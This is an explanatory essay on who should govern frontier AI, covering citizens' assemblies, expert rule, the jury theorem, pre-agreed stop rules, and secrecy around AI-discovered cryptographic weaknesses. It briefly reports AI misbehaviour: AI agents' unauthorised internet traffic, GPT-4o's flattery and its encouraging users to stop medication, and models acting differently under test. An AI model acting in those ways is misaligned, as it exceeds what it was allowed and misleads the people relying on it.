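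Governments can represent their citizens abroad, and they have begun to do so on AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes a UN scientific panel of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established. The panel published its first assessment on July 1, and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI followed in Geneva. Finlay's model for governing AI is civil aviation, where governments created a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national safety rules.

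The aviation agency works largely because every country wants foreign aircraft to land safely and its own aircraft to be welcome elsewhere. Countries may have less in common over AI, since one country can gain from a model whose risks fall on others. The UN General Assembly also gives each state one vote, so India's 1.4 billion people have the same say as Tuvalu's 10,000 or so, and many of the governments that cast these votes are not democratic. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to the UN talks.

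### Three rounds of consultation

Landemore has outlined how people might take part directly. She would ideally begin with citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she fears that AI is moving too fast for that. In August 2026 she therefore proposed a consultation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

- **Asking AI users.** Chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution within months, and show where regions disagreed.
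- **Online discussion.** People from different countries would talk with one another in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They could correct or replace parts of the draft.
- **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first tier would depend on the developers, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. This tier would give the world at least a draft in case time ran out before the slower tiers could take over.

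Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, also want the global assembly to act as the trusted witness to an agreed slowdown. Members chosen by lot could hardly inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators. They would contribute by questioning those evaluators in public and perhaps helping to choose them.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a sensible division of labour. Assemblies would say how much risk a society should accept and later review whether institutions had respected that limit, but they would not investigate technical incidents. Landemore's consultation on what AI is for fits this division better than the role of witness does.

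### Whom would the assembly represent?

A global assembly chosen by lot would give everyone an equal chance of taking part, which satisfies Kolodny's version of equality, but with 1,000 seats and about eight billion people, that chance would be one in eight million. If the seats matched population, India and China would have more than 170 each and the United States about 40. That is fair by population, but Congress would be reluctant to obey a body that had so few American members and judged mostly American companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments.

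The first tier would be much less representative. More than two billion people have no internet access, and the three chatbots share users, so adding their user counts would overstate how many people they reach. People who avoid AI because it took their work would also be missing. Landemore concedes that a document from such a group would have limited legitimacy, but answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected this instead of starting again. The comparison supports improving an imperfect document, but women had to live under those constitutions for generations before they could vote. An early draft of an AI constitution should therefore be easy to change.

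*World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement* explains why early conclusions could do harm. If a world assembly on the environment had met in the early 1970s and decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change was a problem for the distant future, governments might have cited that conclusion for decades. An AI assembly might make a similar mistake, or it might be the only one the world ever holds.

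### Who would run it?

The same announcement predicts that AI safety would not come up unprompted in most assemblies outside a few countries. If the organisers invited experts to talk about catastrophe, critics could accuse them of steering the members, but without those experts the members might overlook the largest danger.

In Landemore's first tier, the developers would have much of this influence because their models would interview people, summarise the answers and write the draft. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often gave answers that reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. Such a model might summarise a billion religious people's answers in terms few of them would recognise. Landemore suggests having several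 models debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few labs would still control them all.

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) finds that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams in OpenAI's 2023 grant programme and concluded that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They would like to see other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the industry.

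Some critics doubt that randomly chosen panels are the right form at all. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that the usual focus on deliberation and selection by lot leads researchers to ask the wrong questions about AI and democracy. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* openly speculates that this kind of democracy appeals both to well-meaning engineers and to people with more selfish motives. One possible reason is that a panel disbands after delivering its report, while a union or a political party can keep putting pressure on a company that ignores it.

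### Who would obey it?

Landemore does not expect courts to enforce a global AI constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many countries violate daily but which gained influence over decades because governments and campaigners kept citing it. That may be too slow for a technology whose dangers she considers urgent.

She also suggests penalising countries or companies that refuse to take part, perhaps by cutting off their access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. But only the governments and companies that control chips could withhold them. The United States is among the most important of these, so the assembly would have to ask for help from one of the powers it was meant to restrain.

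A plan for a US-only citizen panel shows how its decisions could be enforced. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly chosen citizens spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions for AI models. They would choose from texts by developers, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore all three, but the federal government would then refuse to buy its models. Though the panel would decide how models should behave and not whether companies may release them, ignoring it would cost a company sales, unlike ignoring a global declaration.

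A government could give a global assembly some of the same force. For example, Congress could require an AI regulator to consider the assembly's recommendations and publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. The translator in Brazil would then have a small chance of a seat and a right to an answer from the regulator. She would still have no vote in US elections, and American voters could have the law repealed without her consent.

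## Could shared decisions cope with expertise, speed and secrecy?

A regulator that had to respond to an assembly's recommendations might doubt their value. The assembly's members would know less about models than the people who build them. They might take months over an urgent decision, and some of the evidence might be too dangerous to show them.

### Rule by the people who know most

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues against equal votes in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never changes a national election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves or correct their biases, yet everyone has to live with the result. Brennan compares such voters to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The man could fairly complain even if the jury happened to be right, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to competent decisions when the stakes are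 high. He would replace democracy with *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, if it gave better results. People who passed a test might get extra votes, or a council of them might have the power to veto laws but not write them.

A council like that could block a dangerous model that badly informed legislators had allowed. But Brennan's principle also applies to companies. A patient has the same complaint against a chief executive who approves a model carelessly as against a careless electorate. The principle therefore favours developers only if they are good at judging dangers to other people.

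David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know more than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat without having any right to make him eat it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A test of expertise might also select a group whose shared biases do more harm than its knowledge does good, even if nobody can identify those biases in advance.

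Giving more say to the people who know most about frontier AI would introduce a bias, because many of them work for developers, own shares in them or hope to join them. If a test of knowledge determined who could take part, whoever wrote it would decide what counts as knowledge. Questions about training methods would favour engineers, for example, while questions about how long a hospital can run without computers would favour hospital administrators.

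To address part of this problem, Brennan suggests that a government could ask a large sample of people what they want, test their basic knowledge, and estimate statistically what a public with the same mix of ages, incomes and races would want if everyone knew the facts. The estimate would correct for some groups doing better on the test, but it would not help much where experts disagree about the facts, as they do about the dangers of AI.

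Estlund doesn't think equality is enough either. Tossing a coin treats everyone equally, but few people would let a coin decide on a release. Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) gives a reason to expect ordinary people to do better than chance. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which the best problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, so a more varied group can outperform them. She argues that including many people is the safest way to get variety, since nobody can predict which problems will come up.

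The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem behind the model is close to trivial and can't support such claims about real groups. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution once somebody finds it, which is doubtful when the question is whether an AI model behaves differently during tests. Still, people with varied experience sometimes catch what specialists miss. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* recounts that OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 without realising it was a problem, and users soon found it encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The users knew little about how OpenAI had trained the model, but between them they had tried it in far more situations than the company had.

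### When a crowd is more reliable than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a large group can be much more reliable than any of its members. His jury theorem covers a question with two possible answers, one correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right and that voters make their mistakes independently. The table shows the chance that the majority is right.

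| Number of voters | Each is right 55% of the time | Each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

If 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, about 551 will vote correctly on average, typically give or take 16. The majority will be wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly, which is very unlikely. The crowd would be more reliable than three independent experts who were each right 90 per cent of the time, since the experts' majority would be right 97 per cent of the time. But if each voter were right only 45 per cent of the time, the crowd's majority would almost certainly be wrong.

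The theorem therefore supports Landemore if people are usually a little better than chance, and Brennan if they share a misconception. Neither can assume which condition holds for a question as unfamiliar as whether a model could escape its developer's control.

Sharing information also breaks the result. Suppose all 1,001 voters read the same safety report, which points to the right answer nine times out of ten. When it does, each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right. When the report is misleading, each has only a 10 per cent chance. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall:

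0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

But the majority is now right only about 90 per cent of the time, because a misleading report leads most voters to the wrong answer at once. Adding a million voters would not help. Franz Dietrich and Christian List worked out a general version of this limit in 2004 for juries whose members all have the same evidence.

### Questions that experts can't settle

The jury theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can help someone shut down a hospital's computers is a factual question that tests can help answer, but how much of that danger to accept in return for faster medical research depends on people's values.

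Two panel members might agree that a release would save 300 lives and create a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, which is 100 deaths on average. One would release the model because 300 is more than 100. The other would refuse, because she thinks a society should avoid a catastrophe even if that means more deaths on average. Learning more about AI wouldn't resolve their disagreement. A third member might weigh lives as the first does but put the chance of the accident at 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 deaths on average, and so refuse. He and the first member disagree about a fact, and better tests might settle it.

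This suggests that experts should estimate the risks and that the public or its representatives should decide which risks to accept. The Cambridge panel on genetic research worked roughly like this. By contrast, OpenAI decides for itself whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable, although its engineers' skill gives it no special authority on that question.

In practice the two kinds of question are hard to keep apart. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that before accepting a hypothesis, a scientist must decide how strong the evidence has to be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evaluator who calls a model "safe" has decided how much doubt other people should tolerate. She could instead report that the chance of a serious accident is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, explain why, and let others decide whether that is safe enough.

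### Institutions that move too slowly

A panel needs time to hear evidence, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that political institutions have enough. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act.

Strict rules can also come too early. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which dangers would matter or how to test for them, so such rules might have missed the real ones. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency at first. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

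Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

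This proposal deals with slow legislatures by asking them to act only once. Congress would decide which dangers count, and the testers and the agency would apply the law to each model. Voters would have some influence over the law but hardly any over how it is applied. The narrow scope protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it also means nobody could block a model for harming translators' livelihoods. Amodei would help translators in other ways, such as wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

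The agency might also become as slow as drug regulators, especially if the public blamed it for disasters it allowed but not for benefits it delayed. In the same essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American and European regulators, and he wants them to move faster.

### A stop agreed in advance

American stock exchanges generally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. The exchanges and their regulator agreed on this rule beforehand, so nobody has to debate the halt during a panic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for something similar for frontier AI.

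They would put an independent supervisor inside each developer. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and would be paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, the supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment.

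Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build a model and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. After two years the developer will have built six models, of which the team will have checked three. To limit this backlog, the developer would say in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

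OpenAI's blueprint for Congress has the opposite default and allows the model's release when testers fall behind. If testers are often late, the choice of default could matter more than who has the formal power to refuse.

Developers, like public bodies, can be slow to check AI systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access to the systems and did not have to wait for a panel.

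Even with a fixed rule, someone has to set the level of capability that triggers a stop, choose how to measure it and judge whether a model has reached it. The supervisor might also be too timid to act. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act.

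They would start with contracts, because a developer can sign one without waiting for a new law. But a company could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad if stopping would be expensive, so they expect lasting supervision to need a statute. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, and that work may make them more optimistic about the idea.

This design isn't democratic by itself, because the public doesn't choose the supervisor. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could give the public a say by setting the thresholds and revising them every year or two. The supervisor would then apply the public's limits as quickly as a company could. For dangers that nobody had foreseen, the supervisor would need the power to order a short emergency stop, which under the proposal only the outside body could extend.

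### Evidence that nobody can publish

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not have these weaknesses.

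If the companies published their methods, attackers could try to use them before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems. But the secrecy also makes it hard to debate what to do, because voters can't judge how soon to switch without knowing how serious the weaknesses are. Britain's cybersecurity agency wants the most important services to switch to the new standards by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. Its chief technology officer called this timetable sufficient, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the wait until 2031 "too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch by the middle of 2027.

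Some companies do know more. Matthew Prince, who runs the security firm Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details. Customers of Cloudflare's competitors cannot tell whether those firms know as much.

The public also can't judge whether the research should continue. The National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend it, but they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger.

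The NSA protects American systems and also intercepts foreign communications, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness secret that have nothing to do with the public's safety. Defense One (2026) reports that the agency is taking a central role in evaluating advanced models while trying to obtain more of them for its own work. In this case it publicly urged everyone to switch to safer standards, but outsiders can't check how it weighed protecting systems against intercepting communications.

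Most of these problems would be smaller if governments and companies kept less secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a record's contents may be kept secret, but never its existence. People would learn that a decision was made, who made it, whether anyone objected, and why and for how long part of the record would stay secret. The December 5 statement does some of this by disclosing the weaknesses and the government's involvement, but it names no officials and gives no date for publishing the rest. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

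Cryptography offers some help with secrecy. In the 1980s Goldwasser and two colleagues invented the zero-knowledge proof, which can convince a sceptic that a claim is true without revealing why. According to the blogger extrasmall0, Google has used one to show that it knows how to break certain codes with a quantum computer while keeping the method secret. Such a proof could assure the public that a weakness is real, but it wouldn't help people judge whether 2031 is soon enough to fix it.

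### Representatives who may see the secrets

A panel with security clearance could examine the evidence on everyone else's behalf, but it would have to be small to limit the risk of leaks. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak would be about 12 per cent for a panel of 13, and a leak would be almost certain for a panel of 1,001. But when 13 independent voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 64 per cent of the time, so a small panel has to rely on well-informed members and good advisers rather than on its size.

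Leaks are a danger. On November 29 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted its title in scrambled form. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The paper was harmless and unrelated to the weaknesses that the companies are withholding.

Representatives also gain little from seeing a secret they can't act on. In February 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a short letter to the director of the CIA, saying only that he had sent a classified letter expressing deep concerns about the agency's activities. He said this was "all that I'm allowed to say publicly", according to Common Dreams' *'Wyden Siren' Sounds Anew as Senator's Cryptic Letter Hints at CIA Wrongdoing*. The Senate's rules let the committee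 start a process to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide.

An AI panel with security clearance would need a power it could use in private. For example, a law could let the government delay a release on secret grounds for 60 days, and only the panel could vote to extend the delay. The public would see the vote but not the reasons for it, so people would have to trust the panel's members. They would have more reason to do so if neither the developer nor the president had chosen the members.

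Publishing the evidence later lets people judge whether that trust was justified. It can't undo a release, but officials may take more care if they know that voters will eventually read the evidence. It can be hard to make officials publish it, though. On March 17, 2026, a secret American court ruled on warrantless surveillance of Americans, and the law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13. By October 27 it had published neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. A deadline would work better if missing it had an automatic consequence, such as ending whatever restriction the secret evidence had justified.

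Choosing when to publish can be hard too. If the companies kept their methods secret until Britain had finished switching to the new standards, voters might not learn until 2035 whether the secrecy had been reasonable.

### How much power each design gives people

Companies and governments can describe almost any of these arrangements as giving people a say. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) makes such claims easier to compare by ranking them on a scale of six "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to a limit on how dangerous a model may be before a company must withhold it.

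| Level | What happens to the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company sets it alone |
| 1 | A citizens' panel recommends a limit, and the company interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | The panel's limit takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure set beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's limit is binding if it is feasible |
| 4 | A binding panel must meet whenever a set condition arises, such as a model reaching a certain test score |
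| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

Most of what AI companies have tried is at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Community Forums there, along with Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written by the public. Anthropic did, however, use one clause from that constitution to train a model it released. They note that the experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand what criteria it would use to accept or reject the public's principles.

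Level 3 has a loophole. Somebody must judge what is feasible, and a company could call an expensive six-month delay infeasible. Letting an outside body make that judgement would do much to close the loophole.

A high level does not guarantee democracy. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues count as level 4, but it was not designed to represent the public. They also warn against giving binding power to an unrepresentative or poorly informed panel, because everyone would then be bound by a bad decision. They therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its power.

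Advocates of shared decisions think the case for sharing a decision is strongest when it burdens outsiders, when those people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Setting the safety limits for release fits this description well. In response to concerns about speed, they argue that companies can act faster than governments and could commission their own panels without waiting for a law. But a company can usually abolish a panel it created voluntarily, as Facebook did with its users' votes, unless it has legally bound itself to keep it.

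### Objecting after a release

All these panels have to be chosen before anyone knows exactly whom a model will hurt. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, think people also need ways to challenge a company's decisions afterwards. Nearly everyone wants to be free from harassment, for instance, but a majority may overlook a kind of harassment that only a minority suffers. A company can also keep awkward questions off a panel's agenda.

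Cohen and Suzor argue that people can challenge a company effectively only if they can organise, power is divided, and some sources of information are outside the company's control. An association of translators that has its own data on lost work, and can take it to a regulator or court, is much harder for OpenAI to ignore than a lone translator who complains. Cohen and Suzor would also leave room for protest outside official channels, like that of the San Francisco activists who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

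Individual complaints are more useful when somebody collects them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts when a certain pattern appears. American health officials already do this with vaccines, and investigate if they receive unusually many reports of heart inflammation after a particular vaccine. A hospital could do the same with software that takes notes for doctors, and might discover that the software often makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule.

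GPT-4o's flattery came to light without a reporting system because it affected many people and made entertaining posts. A fault that harmed only a few patients might never spread on social media, but a reporting system could still reveal it. If a product normally draws about 100 reports of some problem a week, chance will usually move the number by only 10 or so, and 160 reports would be a strong sign that something had changed. The increase could also come from an organised campaign, so somebody would have to check.

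The power of such a system depends on who runs it. If OpenAI collected the reports, it could decide how to respond, which would be little better than level 1. If a regulator collected them and had to suspend a model when serious reports passed a set number, users could together trigger a suspension without anyone having chosen them in advance. That would work only for models that someone can still switch off. It would also miss people who don't know that a model has harmed them, such as a patient whose hospital never finds out which model its attackers used.
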